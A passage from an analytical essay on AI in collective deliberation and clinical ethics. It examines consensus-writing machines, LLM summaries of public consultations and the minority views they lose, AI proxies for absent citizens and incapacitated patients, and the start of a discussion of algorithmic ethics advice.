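The members may have come to agree that the doctors should stop treatment. They may have compromised, for example by continuing for ten days and then reviewing the case. Those who wanted to stop at once still think that would be better, but each side has given something up and can explain why the plan is acceptable. Or some members may have acquiesced, signing because they were outnumbered or tired, without changing their minds or getting anything in return. The statement may also be vague. Everyone can endorse "treatment must respect the patient's dignity" even if half of them think dignity requires stopping and half think it doesn't.

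Agreement, compromise, acquiescence and vague wording can all produce the same approval score. A vague statement is the worst basis for a decision because it leaves the disagreement unresolved, so the doctor who has to act on it must make the choice. Asking members what the statement rules out will show whether it is vague. Asking what they would have chosen alone separates agreement from compromise, and asking what the other side gave up for them helps identify acquiescence.

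The 2024 experiments provide some evidence of real agreement, since participants' positions on the fixed claims converged. But participants said their view had moved closer to the group's in only 30.1% of cases and had not changed in 60.3%. In 66.6% of cases, they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. The last two figures overlap, so in at least a quarter of cases participants reported no change of mind and still preferred the machine's text to their own. The text may have put their view better than they had managed in five minutes, or it may have been broad enough to fit several views, and the survey results are consistent with both explanations.

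There is less evidence of acquiescence. According to Tessler and colleagues, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view, and they usually felt they had influenced the result. Writing in private probably helped. But nothing in their lives depended on the outcome, so they had little reason to feel pressured.

Palomo Hernández objects to the aim of maximising endorsement. He argues that the machine treats agreement as necessary, whereas a deliberation can succeed by showing that people have irreconcilable positions. He points out that Habermas himself called consensus "unattainable" in a 2022 article. Habermas asks people to argue with a willingness to reach agreement, and any result must stay open to challenge. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar argument by Volpe, who thinks that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation.

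The designers reply that a group statement need not express a single view. In 2024 they wrote that people may endorse one as a fair record of "settled disagreement", and in 2026 they added that it could say what the group agrees on and where it still differs. This answers part of the objection. A statement that describes a disagreement can be very useful, and a hospital committee might well prefer one to a forced verdict. But the machine learned to write statements that people endorse, so it will describe a disagreement only when that kind of statement is popular. The election also produces a winner even if everyone dislikes all the candidate statements. For it to be possible for no statement to win, an organiser would have to set a minimum level of approval in advance.

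His second objection is that the participants never exchange arguments. They read the machine's text instead of one another's, so they can't ask each other for reasons or respond to them. If they change their minds, he says, an algorithm's prediction of what they will accept has caused it. The technology researcher Henrik Skaug Sætra adds, in *Computation and Deliberation* in Communications of the ACM, that the experiments did not measure whether people gained respect, trust or empathy for those they disagreed with, and that the machine might only have found them a "linguistic compromise".

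Tessler and colleagues acknowledge the loss of personal contact, but they see advantages in keeping people apart. Human mediators also meet the parties separately, which is called caucus mediation, and participants may be more honest when nobody can judge them. Many participants said they had learned about other viewpoints. The designers call it an open empirical question whether trust between participants is needed for a good proposal that people will stick to.

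The control experiment does not show that the machine reduces division more than a discussion would, because its participants rated one another's written opinions instead of having a conversation. AI can also support deliberation without keeping participants apart. The 2026 paper cites a study by Gelauff and colleagues of Stanford's online platform, where people talk by video with an automated moderator. Participants rated these discussions about as highly as people with human moderators rated theirs.

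Palomo Hernández's third objection is that the machine reduces people to writing and rating. They act only four times, twice to write and twice to evaluate, while the machine does the work in between. He compares this to a production line in which participants supply material for political agreements. The designers answer that the machine only makes proposals, which people can criticise, refine and reject. They also suggest that a human facilitator could edit its drafts before the group sees them, and that participants could inspect and correct the reward model's predictions.

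The tests for displacement give mixed results here. Participants have power over the outcome, because their votes choose the statement and their critiques change it. The result on alternatives is weaker, because participants cannot add a statement to the ballot. Nobody asks them to defend their choice, so the procedure provides no evidence about their reasons. Palomo Hernández worked only from the designers' publications and did not observe the machine in use, but these limits are visible in the published procedure.

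Lazar and Manuali argue that approval alone cannot show that a generated statement is a substantive advance, because the statement may be "simply vague enough to obscure disagreement". They also suspect that the approval depends on the setting, since the participants had agreed to take part in a friendly, low-stakes experiment and would quickly sort the statements by side in a real political fight.

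While preparing their trial, Fish and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes wrote sentences that nobody could dispute and that took no position, such as "Abortion is a sensitive and controversial topic that evokes strong emotions". They built a filter for such statements, but in the end there were none to remove. They also designed their method around statements that express a whole viewpoint, because they expected that collecting separate points of agreement would produce vague, inoffensive lists.

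Lazar and Manuali are less convincing when they say that 16% of people in that trial saw a significant gap between the statements and the opinions behind them. The raters had not supplied those opinions. They judged how well a statement captured their own views, and 15 of the 16 who gave a mark below the top two still said it did so "well" or "very well".

Outside readers found the Habermas Machine's statements more informative than the human mediators'. That is evidence against empty wording, but it does not show that the five members of a group understood a statement in the same way. In 2026, Tessler and colleagues conceded that the danger grows with group size, and that seeking endorsement from a very large group might produce "short, bland statements".

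Their proposed remedy is to work in stages. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten, and the machine would look for common ground at each table, then within each cluster of ten tables, and then across the clusters. Residents could check the statements at every stage, and each statement would have to satisfy only a few parties. But a view held by one resident at every table would have 100 supporters and still never reach the second stage if every table's statement omitted it.

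## Faithful summaries and the views they lose

Officials who receive thousands of comments often work from a summary, which can leave out views even when nobody is seeking common ground. A faithful summary is accurate, containing nothing that people did not say; complete, leaving out nothing important; and proportionate, giving each view about the weight it has in the comments.

Suppose a hospital group wants to send patients home sooner after surgery and monitor them by phone. It has tried this in one town and asks for comments before extending it. Of the 1,000 people who reply, 640 like the idea of going home sooner and 348 worry about the burden on relatives. The other 12 report that they or a relative became seriously ill at home during the trial and that nobody answered the emergency number. An LLM summarises the replies: "Most respondents welcomed the plan. About a third were concerned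 about the burden on relatives."

Both sentences are accurate. They are also proportionate, since 12 comments out of 1,000 would get only three words in a 250-word summary. But the summary is incomplete, and the hospital's ethics committee would probably want to hear about those 12 people first. Another supporter would add little to the 640, but one well-documented case of harm might be enough to halt the plan until somebody fixes the phone line.

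A summary can be both complete and proportionate if it describes the 12 cases properly, which takes far more than three words, and states that 12 people in 1,000 reported them. Deciding what is important is harder. Counting comments cannot settle that, so the decision is partly moral, like choosing five concerns out of fifty for an agenda.

American law also requires more than counting public comments. Federal agencies must answer the significant comments on a proposed rule, as *DOCKET* (2026) explains. The paper compares comments that LLMs wrote on such rules with comments from people. Procedure was the subject of 60% of the LLMs' claims and 16% of people's. Only 0.8% of the LLMs' claims drew on lived experience. These were not summaries, but the paper argues that a summariser with the same leaning would give an agency only what a typical lawyer would have said. Such a summariser would probably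 miss the 12 patients.

Lazar and Manuali cite similar evidence about summaries. Wu and colleagues found that LLMs captured the most frequent points well but often missed rare, informative ones. When Boulos and colleagues used LLMs to analyse comments sent to a US agency, the LLMs often introduced small but significant changes of meaning.

### Whose opinions go missing

The Habermas Machine gave minorities at least their share of weight, but in groups of about five. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (Zhu et al., 2025) tested summaries of many more opinions. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions, and had five LLMs write 750 summaries. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion, read a summary on the same question and rated how well it represented their opinion and how informative, neutral and useful for policy it was.

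The researchers used these ratings to train a small model that predicts how a person with a given opinion would rate a given summary. They then used it to score summaries by 18 LLMs on a scale from 0 to 1. The LLMs' average scores all fell between 0.55 and 0.62. Scores rose as the LLMs were given more opinions to summarise, up to about 100, and then levelled off.

To study minority views, the researchers asked 1,000 new participants about tariffs and another 1,000 about how AI was changing their lives. Participants also said whether they thought their opinion differed from most Americans'. All the LLMs were worse at representing those who thought it did. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI, or roughly 0.6 and 0.2 of a point on the five-point scale participants had used.

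People can misjudge how unusual their views are. One participant wanted more data before judging tariffs and felt alone in this, though many others had written something similar. Another liked tariffs for restarting conversations about race and did not think this was a minority view. So the researchers also used software to identify rare opinions. Fewer than one in ten of the people who either saw themselves as a minority or held a rare opinion belonged to both groups, but the summaries represented both groups worse. For the rare opinions, the average gap was 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI, compared with at most 0.002 for groups picked at random.

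These gaps are predictions, because no participant rated the summaries of 1,000 opinions. The trained model's scores correlated with people's ratings at only 0.48, although the best general-purpose LLM reached only about 0.20. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, since a hesitant opinion gives any summary less to match. That explanation is weaker for people with unusual but definite views. Even with an average gap of 0.03, the summary could also ignore a few people completely.

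*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) shows more precisely which speakers LLM summaries leave out. The researchers had five LLMs summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006. A separate LLM then extracted everything each summary attributed to a particular speaker, and the researchers compared this with the original speech. Three experts checked a sample of 30 extractions and judged 96% of them accurate.

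They worked speaker by speaker because the usual automatic scores compare a whole summary with a whole debate and can miss serious mistakes. In a made-up debate about office spending, a summary that swapped the views of a supporter and an opponent scored 0.72, while a correct paraphrase scored 0.62. Scoring each speaker separately put the paraphrase ahead, 0.56 to 0.50.

The summaries generally represented speakers in the middle of a debate least well. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, left out many of them entirely, while GPT-5 showed the least bias of this kind. The summaries were also less faithful to speeches in languages with less text online, even when the LLMs worked from the Parliament's official English translations. The Claude models covered speeches by left-of-centre parties more fully than those by other parties, mainly because they left out more of what the other parties had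 said. A check for invented content would not have revealed this.

Telling the LLMs to give all speakers equal attention did not help, but summarising in stages did. An LLM first summarised each speech separately under fixed headings, including the issue, the speaker's position, the arguments and any proposals. In the version that worked best, it then combined all the speakers' entries under each heading and wrote the final summary from those. This greatly reduced the bias against speakers in the middle. With GPT-5 and the Claude models, the difference shrank partly because the staged summaries captured the first speakers' speeches less well. The gaps between languages and parties remained. With Phi-4, the party gap became measurable only once the staged method had reduced the number of speakers left out entirely.

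### How governments sort responses

The UK government runs around 600 public consultations a year, and some draw more than 100,000 responses. Analysing one can take months and cost up to £100,000, according to Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. The Incubator, a team inside government, has built a tool called Consult to do most of this work. Consult proposes a list of themes for each question, and officials edit the list. An LLM then tags every response with the themes it mentions. Officials can see how often each theme came up and read the responses tagged with it.

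Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a consultation on health and disability benefits, in which 125 reviewers checked the theme tags on 87,738 responses. It measures agreement with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when Consult misses a theme or adds a wrong one. If a reviewer finds themes A and C in a response and Consult finds only A, the score is 0.67. Consult averaged 0.816 against a single reviewer, while two reviewers averaged 0.710 against each other.

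Consult therefore appears more consistent with people than people are with one another, but the design of the test favours it. Reviewers started from Consult's tags and changed the ones they disagreed with, typically in about 19 seconds. When two people correct the same draft in different places, each corrected version stays closer to the draft than to the other.

The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) includes a test without this problem. CAT does much the same job as Consult, and the department compared its tags with those assigned by people who had not seen CAT's. The F1 score was 0.75 in this blind test, against 0.93 when researchers corrected CAT's own tags. The two tests used different questions, so the gap does not measure the effect of seeing the tool's answer first, but the blind score is the better guide. CAT still agreed with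 people about as well as they agreed with one another, scoring 0.56 against their 0.52 on a scale that corrects for chance.

These averages reveal little about rare comments like those of the 12 patients. When the Incubator for AI tested whether Consult's errors changed the ranking of themes, it excluded any theme found in fewer than 5% of responses. In the hospital's consultation, that would exclude anything mentioned by fewer than 50 people. Reviewers also marked 4.5% of responses, more than 3,000, as raising something not on the list of themes. The Incubator reasonably concludes that the list missed no common theme, but a rare report of harm could easily be among those 3,000. The rate was almost the same for people with and without disabilities, which is reassuring. Reviewers added about three times as many tags as they removed, so Consult missed themes more often than it wrongly assigned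 them.

To improve completeness, CAT has a separate step that looks for what the Department for Transport calls golden insights, which are points that only a few people make but that matter for policy. Officials then read a random sample of responses to see what the tool has missed, and a calculator suggests how many to read. In the department's example, reading 120 of 5,000 responses is enough for 95% confidence that every main theme turns up in the sample, assuming each appears in at least 5% of responses. An official who read 120 of the hospital's 1,000 comments would have about a one in five chance of seeing none of the 12 reports.

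Consult had a waiting list in July 2026, with a rollout across government planned for 2027, according to the UK government's *Consult* (2026). The government has said it will use the tool on major consultations without officials manually reviewing every response, though they will still review the themes and how the tool sorts responses into them. Nesta, a British innovation charity, reported that most people were comfortable with Consult, partly because it has human oversight and does not make decisions. But if Consult leaves a report of harm untagged, the people making the decisions may never see it.

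### Voting on people's own sentences

Polis, an online platform, leaves people's statements as they wrote them. Participants post short statements and vote on one another's. The software records the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Most of the table is empty because people vote on only some of the statements and new ones keep arriving. The software uses principal component analysis to find the main patterns of disagreement and place people on a map, with those who voted alike close together. It then sorts people into two to five groups and shows which statements divide the groups and which have support in all of them.

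*Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes how vTaiwan, the Taiwanese scheme behind the Recursive Public project, used Polis to consult people on AI regulation and found five opinion groups. The paper proposes structuring an in-person discussion around the statements that divide such groups, so that deliberation starts from the groupings instead of ending with them.

Polis does well on accuracy, because participants write the statements themselves, and on proportion, because it counts votes, but completeness is harder. One of the 12 patients could post a statement about the emergency number, but most voters would know nothing about the problem and might skip it. The 12 would also be unlikely to form a visible group, because they may disagree about everything else and the software looks for at most five groups. Their statement would stay on the record but not appear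 among the main results. Tessler and colleagues add that voting on separate statements can miss the reasoning behind them. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, describes how the results also depend on who builds the platform, who runs the consultation and who takes part.

Organisers can also choose a short list of people's own statements under a rule that guarantees fair representation. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) compares ways of doing this, including justified representation, the standard that De and colleagues applied to questions for experts. According to the paper, two very popular opinions may be enough to meet this standard on a list of seven, in which case it doesn't restrict the choice of the other five. The standard also protects only large groups. With seven statements for 1,000 people, a group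 needs at least 143 members to be protected. Protecting a group of 12 would require a list of 84 statements.

### How good a machine has to be

People who summarise consultations also omit and distort. Researchers usually draw up their themes from a sample, and the Department for Transport recommends using 100 to 200 responses. A sample of 100 from the hospital's consultation would have more than a one in four chance of missing all 12 reports. In very large consultations, officials sometimes never analyse the remaining responses. CAT processes every response, so even if it is no more accurate than people, it may pick up comments that nobody would otherwise have read.

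Lazar and Manuali nevertheless want to hold LLMs to a higher standard than people. Human summarisers can answer for their mistakes, and their biases tend to cancel out because each handles only a limited amount of text. A single LLM can process far more text and repeat the same bias throughout. Developers can also adjust an LLM directly, so it is reasonable to expect more of it. And if a summary is easy to challenge, the side it disfavours has a reason to reject it.

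The point about repetition is the most persuasive. If one civil servant tends to skip personal stories, the damage is limited to the consultations that person works on. The results in *DOCKET* suggest that an LLM may have the same tendency, which would affect every consultation it processes. CAT analyses the responses several times in shuffled order and combines the results. This should even out random errors, but similar models may all miss the same kind of comment.

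Evaluators usually score a tool by its agreement with human reviewers, which also makes it hard to establish that the tool performs as well as people. The score does not fall if the tool and the reviewers both overlook the 12 patients, but it does fall if the tool finds a real theme that the reviewers missed. In the blind test, only half of CAT's themes matched one on the human list, and the Department for Transport did not establish how many of the others were real, trivial or invented. *When Models Disagree* (2026), which examines LLM analysis of 1,260 comments on an American food aid rule, warns that accuracy scores can make an analysis look valid when nobody has checked whether it represents what the public submitted.

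The right standard depends on the kind of error. For routine tagging, a tool only needs to be as accurate as people, because a few misplaced tags rarely change which themes rank highest. For reports of serious harm, it should do better than a person reading a sample. Evaluators could test this by planting 12 such reports among 1,000 real comments and counting how many reach the summary.

### Summaries in tiers

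A summary of 1,000 opinions is hard to check, because finding an invented or missing view could mean reading all of them. Tessler and colleagues propose their tables of ten partly for this reason. The idea of dividing work into parts that people can check comes from research on supervising AI systems whose work is too large or difficult to check as a whole. Wu and colleagues used it in 2021 to summarise entire books with a version of GPT-3 that could take in only about 1,500 words at a time.

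With tables of ten, each resident would have to read only three statements. They could compare their table's statement with the ten opinions given there and object if something was missing. They could then check whether the point was also in the cluster's statement and the final one.

Software carried out all the stages in the parliamentary study, and no speaker checked the results. The language and party gaps that remained suggest that dividing the work into stages is not enough without such checks. Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier research in which summarising in stages improved summaries of scientific papers but worsened summaries of other material. They suspect that this works only when the stages follow real divisions in the material, such as separate speeches.

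The 12 patients' reports could still drop out at the first stage, since most of the patients would probably sit at different tables. To prevent this, each table could send up a list of reported harms with its statement, without merging the reports or voting on them. Combining the lists would reveal 12 similar cases, which the people at any one table could not have seen.

Tessler and colleagues say that tiered deliberation still needs testing in real settings. Respondents to an ordinary consultation never meet, but an organiser could still use the checking step by sending them the themes the software assigned to their comments and asking what it missed.

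## AI proxies for absent citizens and patients

Most citizens do not answer consultations, and some patients can no longer speak, so nobody can check a summary against their views. Researchers have proposed AI proxies for both groups. These systems predict what a particular person would say or want and speak in that person's place.

People already have other ways of acting for someone who is absent, and a proxy is easy to confuse with them.

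| Role | In politics | In a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| A delegate carries out the person's instructions | A friend casts your vote as you told her to | A doctor follows a patient's written directive |
| A trustee does what he or she thinks best for the person | A member of parliament defies local opinion for the voters' own good | A doctor chooses for a patient about whom nobody knows anything |
| A proxy answers as it predicts the person would | An LLM votes in your name | An LLM answers for an unconscious patient |
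| Evidence informs whoever decides | An opinion poll | A daughter's memory of a conversation |

Doctors can use the same software as evidence, by weighing its prediction alongside what the family remembers, or as a proxy, by treating the prediction as the patient's answer.

Relatives who decide for a patient, known as surrogates, often have to predict too. Under the standard of substituted judgement, they should choose what the patient would have chosen, not what they would prefer. The University of Miami Miller School of Medicine's *Putting AI to the Test* reports that the ethicist Kenneth Goodman thought a chatbot might qualify as a surrogate if it could convey a patient's likely wishes and not just its own opinion. Answers from four of the five LLMs in the study rejected the idea, and the fifth LLM's answer moved to a different subject.

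### Predicting what citizens would choose

Political parties offer policies in bundles, so a voter who likes one party's health policy and another's tax policy has to give up one of them. A proxy that knew the voter's views could vote on each policy separately. Gudiño-Rosero and his colleagues tested whether LLMs could predict such votes (*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, 2026). During Brazil's 2022 election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals. The 67 proposals came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro.

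Six LLMs trained on the choices of half the volunteers predicted the choices of the other half from facts such as age, sex, education, location and political leaning. Llama 2 did best, with 76.7% correct, and GPT-3.5 got 70.4%, compared with 50% for random guessing. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the LLMs also beat a tougher baseline, which assumes that left-wing people always pick Lula's proposals and conservatives always pick Bolsonaro's. When both proposals came from the same candidate, where this rule doesn't apply, the LLMs were right 65 to 77% of the time.

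These are old, small LLMs, and newer ones might do better. But the predictions were based on only a few facts about each person, so two people who shared those facts would get the same proxy. All six LLMs also predicted left-leaning and college-educated volunteers more accurately than others, even after the researchers balanced the training data. If such proxies voted, they would misrepresent conservatives and people without degrees more often.

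Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, used more personal data, from 2,290 people in the UK who had written opinions for an AI mediator of the Habermas Machine type and then criticised its draft statement. An LLM read a person's opinion and the draft, then wrote the critique in that person's place. The mediator then revised the draft as usual.

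One participant accepted a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger of two trained LLMs included this warning in its critique of the draft, but the smaller one left it out and wrote that the draft captured "the nuances of the issue well". Across the experiment, a model that estimates people's agreement predicted that participants would like the final statement about equally whether they or the trained LLMs wrote the critiques, but no participants checked this prediction.

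Jarrett and colleagues define a good representative as one that leads to an equally good outcome for the person, even if it uses different words. Ignoring differences of style is sensible, but this definition can also hide a serious failure. If nine members of a panel favour a policy and the tenth opposes it, a proxy that wrongly votes yes for the tenth member leaves the result unchanged, so it counts as a good representative. Something similar may have happened in the experiment. When the researchers replaced only one person's critique, an LLM judge rated the resulting statements about equally close to the original, whichever LLM had written the substitute. Jarrett and colleagues think this is because the mediator tends to disregard unusual critiques. They intend their proxies for simulations that test a procedure before people use it, not as substitutes for accountable people.

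### Proxies that deliberate

Habermolt, a public website, goes further by using proxies in live deliberations. Each user has an agent, an LLM-based program that can act without being told to each time. The agent interviews its user and keeps notes, which it uses in every later deliberation. At intervals the user sets, it checks the open deliberations and joins those its notes seem to cover. It writes an opinion in the user's name and ranks the proposed group statements. It can also propose a statement if an important position seems to be missing. The Schulze method determines the winning statement from the agents' rankings.

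A Habermolt user, unlike a participant in the Habermas Machine experiments, may write nothing, cast no vote and be unaware of the deliberation. Users can edit their agent's notes, opinions and rankings at any time, and the software then recalculates the winner. A weekly email shows each user the action that an LLM rates most likely to have misrepresented them.

By May 2026 the site had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents. *Habermolt*, the report on the project, compares opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone with opinions they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic. The opinions written from notes alone were more alike, with a similarity score of 0.745 against 0.649 (identical texts score 1). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive.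 Opinions were just as similar when users ran agents on an LLM of their choice, so the similarity is probably not specific to one model.

The most likely explanation is that an LLM gives its own usual answer when the notes do not settle the question. The evidence is only suggestive, because just 33 opinions followed an interview and an ordinary opinion can still be accurate. Researchers could test this directly by having users write their own opinions first, then comparing them with the agents'.

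If the explanation is right, it supports Lazar and Manuali's doubt about proxies. One argument for letting many people decide is the Condorcet jury theorem, which holds that a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. Proxies that share one LLM's assumptions do not judge independently, so adding more of them may do little to make the majority more reliable.

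Of 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site's own software, only eight had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied with the opinions, or may never have looked at them. When users corrected their agents' notes, opinions already submitted in other deliberations did not change. The software also could not distinguish between a user fixing an agent's mistake and a user changing their mind.

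### Predicting what patients would want

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped at home. Doctors revived her, but her brain had gone too long without oxygen. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

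The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed the Patient Preference Predictor for such cases. Researchers would ask a large sample of the public what treatment they would want in various situations, and record details such as age and sex. A statistical model would then estimate what someone like S would choose. Funer and Hempeler (2026) write in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* that Rid and Wendler imagined three ways to use the result. It could be an aid to discussion, a weak default that stands unless the surrogate objects, or a strong default that stands unless there is a compelling reason to think it contradicts the patient's values. The strong default comes closest to displacing the family's judgement, because the prediction stands unless they can make a case against it.

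Critics objected that a prediction about women of 26 is not about S herself. Earp and colleagues therefore proposed training an LLM on the patient's own emails, social media posts and medical records, and on any answers she had given to questions about treatment. Such a model might predict that S would want the feeding to continue even if most women of her age would not. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues say they are still working on a prototype.

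The best measured result comes from a simpler system. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke et al., 2025) used survey answers from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used information that medical records are likely to contain, and a third used more detailed information about personal preferences. The models were up to 70.6% accurate, and all three predicted participants' choices more accurately than the participants' own partners did.

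Information about the individual seems to have made the predictor only about seven percentage points more accurate than giving everyone the same answer. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) studied 667 people from couples in the same Swiss survey. About 63% of them wanted resuscitation, so answering "yes" for everybody would have been right that often. The comparison is approximate because the two papers used different parts of the survey.

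On another of the survey's questions, 94.6% of the 667 participants said they would want to forgo life-prolonging treatment if they lost capacity and doctors thought recovery unlikely. Their partners predicted their answers correctly 81.3% of the time. Always guessing "no treatment" would have been right 94.6% of the time, but wrong about everyone who wanted treatment. A predictor's average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well it serves people with unusual wishes, who have the most to lose if others assume they are typical.

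Partners can be wrong about each other's wishes. On resuscitation, 27.3% gave the wrong answer, even though they could say that they had no idea. Yet more than 80% believed they knew their partner's wishes about medical treatment rather well or very well. A systematic review cited by Funer and Hempeler found that surrogates were wrong in about a third of hypothetical cases. Earp and colleagues put surrogates' accuracy only slightly above chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically best.

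*Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* (Benzinger, Epping and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 200 anaesthetists and 200 internists in Germany, who often treat patients unable to decide. The doctors read about a hypothetical program that predicts a patient's preferences from the medical record when there is no valid directive. They were hesitant to use it but did not reject it outright, and they were more positive about human ethics support services. Among those whose hospital had no such service, 91.8% wanted one.

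When doctors described the program's benefits and risks in their own words, 122 mentioned speed and 88 mentioned objectivity. The most common worry was that decisions would become less human, which 146 doctors raised. There were also 55 who feared that doctors would rely on the program too much and 46 who feared wrong predictions. The program was hypothetical and the survey gave no accuracy figure for it, so the answers show what doctors think of the idea, not how they would treat a tool with a known record.

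### The argument from accurate prediction

The case for proxies in both settings rests on the same short argument:

1. A decision made for an absent person should follow that person's wishes.
2. A proxy predicts those wishes more accurately than the alternatives.
3. Therefore the proxy should speak for the person.

People's wishes change, which complicates the first premise. Proxies that perfectly captured participants' opinions at the start of the Japanese Deliberative Poll on pensions would have backed the switch to investment funds. After the weekend's discussion, only a minority of participants still supported it. Lazar and Manuali object that proxies built from an initial survey treat preferences as fixed. Asking people again later would help, but it would not let them meet an opponent and see the issue from the other side.

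A developer could instead try to predict what people would think after a discussion. Deliberative Polls, which question participants before and after they deliberate, would be a good test of such predictions. But the developer would still need real people to deliberate first, and to deliberate again when a new issue raised new arguments.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably, and notes that this limits human surrogates as much as AI. One of the German doctors said that healthy people often cannot imagine living with a disability, while people who have one often report a good quality of life and want full treatment. A predictor trained on healthy people's answers could therefore recommend letting someone die who would have adapted to a disability, even if it was right about what that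 person used to want.

The evidence for the second premise is promising for resuscitation decisions but limited for others. Researchers test predictors on healthy people, who can confirm the answer, but Earp and colleagues accept that this is only an approximation. S cannot confirm whether the prediction was right, and she never will if it leads to her death. A predictor's owner may also have its own interests. Some critics in the 2023 review by Benzinger and colleagues feared that hospitals would adjust predictions to suit their budgets.

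Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if speaking for someone were just a matter of getting their answer right. Predicting that someone will agree is different from having their agreement. Suppose an electoral office could predict each vote with 99% accuracy and cancelled the election. The party people wanted would probably take power, but nobody would have chosen it. Taking part may also be valuable in itself, but this objection does not depend on that.

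Advance directives are documents in which people set out their wishes for future treatment. Funer and Hempeler quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who hold that directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary". A patient makes a decision by signing one, much as a person makes a promise by saying "I promise". A prediction only gives other people a reason to believe something about the patient. Funer and Hempeler therefore rank what patients have decided above what others infer about them, and Earp and colleagues accept this ranking. Someone still has to make an inference when a directive is vague or doesn't cover the situation.

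A predictor could draft an advance directive, which the person would edit and approve while still able to. Earp and colleagues credit this idea to Ballantyne and Style in their 2026 reply to critics. It would turn the prediction into a real decision, provided that the person read the draft carefully. Only eight of 91 Habermolt users revised an opinion, so careful reading shouldn't be assumed. A doctor or nurse could go through the draft with the patient.

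The family's role is a further obstacle, because patients can have wishes about who decides as well as about treatment. A man may want his wife to choose for him even if she gets it wrong, because he trusts her or because she will have to live with the result. Earp and colleagues reply that a personalised model could predict this preference as well. But then a model would be predicting whether the patient wanted a model to speak for him, and a wrong prediction would exclude the person he trusted.

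Whatever their accuracy, relatives can also explain why they think the patient would refuse, answer a doctor's questions and remember something relevant during the conversation. Under substituted judgement, they still may not impose their own preferences. Many also find the responsibility distressing. A prediction might ease their guilt, or deepen it if it contradicts their decision.

A prediction might help S's relatives because they have reached an impasse. It would help more if it came with passages from her own messages, which her husband and parents could read and argue about. Without those passages, the family would have a third opinion that nobody could question.

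### Why patients have the stronger case

The alternative to an AI proxy for S is other people's guesses about her, whereas a citizen can say what she thinks, hear the other side and change her mind. Even a very accurate prediction of a citizen's views is therefore a poor substitute for asking her.

Supporters of civic proxies can fairly reply that most people will never take part, so without a proxy they often go unheard, as most patients on the kidney waiting list did. Lazar and Manuali themselves grant that AI agents could represent people's preferences more faithfully than politicians do, and think the experiment worth running. But an organiser can also choose some of the absent people by lot, invite them to deliberate, and use predictions to supplement what they say. In the Brazilian study, Gudiño-Rosero found that a small sample combined with LLM predictions gave a better estimate of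 the whole group's preferences than the sample alone. Used this way, the predictions are evidence, much like a poll, rather than votes cast on other people's behalf.

Mistakes are also harder to correct in a hospital. A citizen can correct her proxy, even if few do, and it casts only one vote among many. S cannot correct a prediction of what she would want, and a decision to stop feeding her is final. Because she cannot say what she wants, a prediction is more useful, but it is also more dangerous for doctors to treat it as her answer.

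The case for prediction is strongest when a patient has no relatives or friends to consult. The doctors would otherwise have to rely on their own view of what is best for a stranger, and even a modestly accurate prediction could tell them something they did not know. If predictions are right about 70% of the time, the doctors would still have to consider whether this patient was one of the three in ten for whom they are wrong.

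## Machine advice on clinical ethics cases

Predicting what a patient would want settles only some clinical ethics cases. Hospital staff may know what a patient wants and still disagree about whether to do it, and some researchers want AI to advise on those cases too.

Ethical advice is a recommendation about what to do in a particular case, with reasons. Suppose a Jehovah's Witness is bleeding heavily and refuses a blood transfusion, fully understanding that she may die. An AI system would be giving advice if it recommended accepting her refusal and offered a reason, for instance that the decision is hers and endangers nobody else. It would not be giving advice if it only listed considerations on both sides, predicted that most ethics committees would accept her refusal, or retrieved a rule, such as the law that lets competent adults refuse treatment.

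A system can fail at any of these tasks. *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation* (2026) reports a test of eight LLMs on 986 questions drawn from Chinese regulations on reproductive ethics. All eight were poor at citing the rules behind their answers. A list of considerations can also leave a doctor no closer to a decision. *Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions* (Kusterbeck, 2024) describes an informal experiment in which the bioethicist Craig Klugman gave Google's Gemini several hospital cases. Gemini offered general steps such as holding a family meeting, its answers became less certain as he added detail, and it recommended an ethics consultation every time.

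### How METHAD turns a case into a number

METHAD's designers wanted it to give a definite recommendation. Meier, Hein and colleagues explain in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (2022) that they built it on four principles proposed by the ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. Doctors should respect patients' choices (autonomy), benefit patients (beneficence), avoid harming them (non-maleficence) and share out care fairly (justice). These principles often conflict, and Beauchamp and Childress do not rank them.

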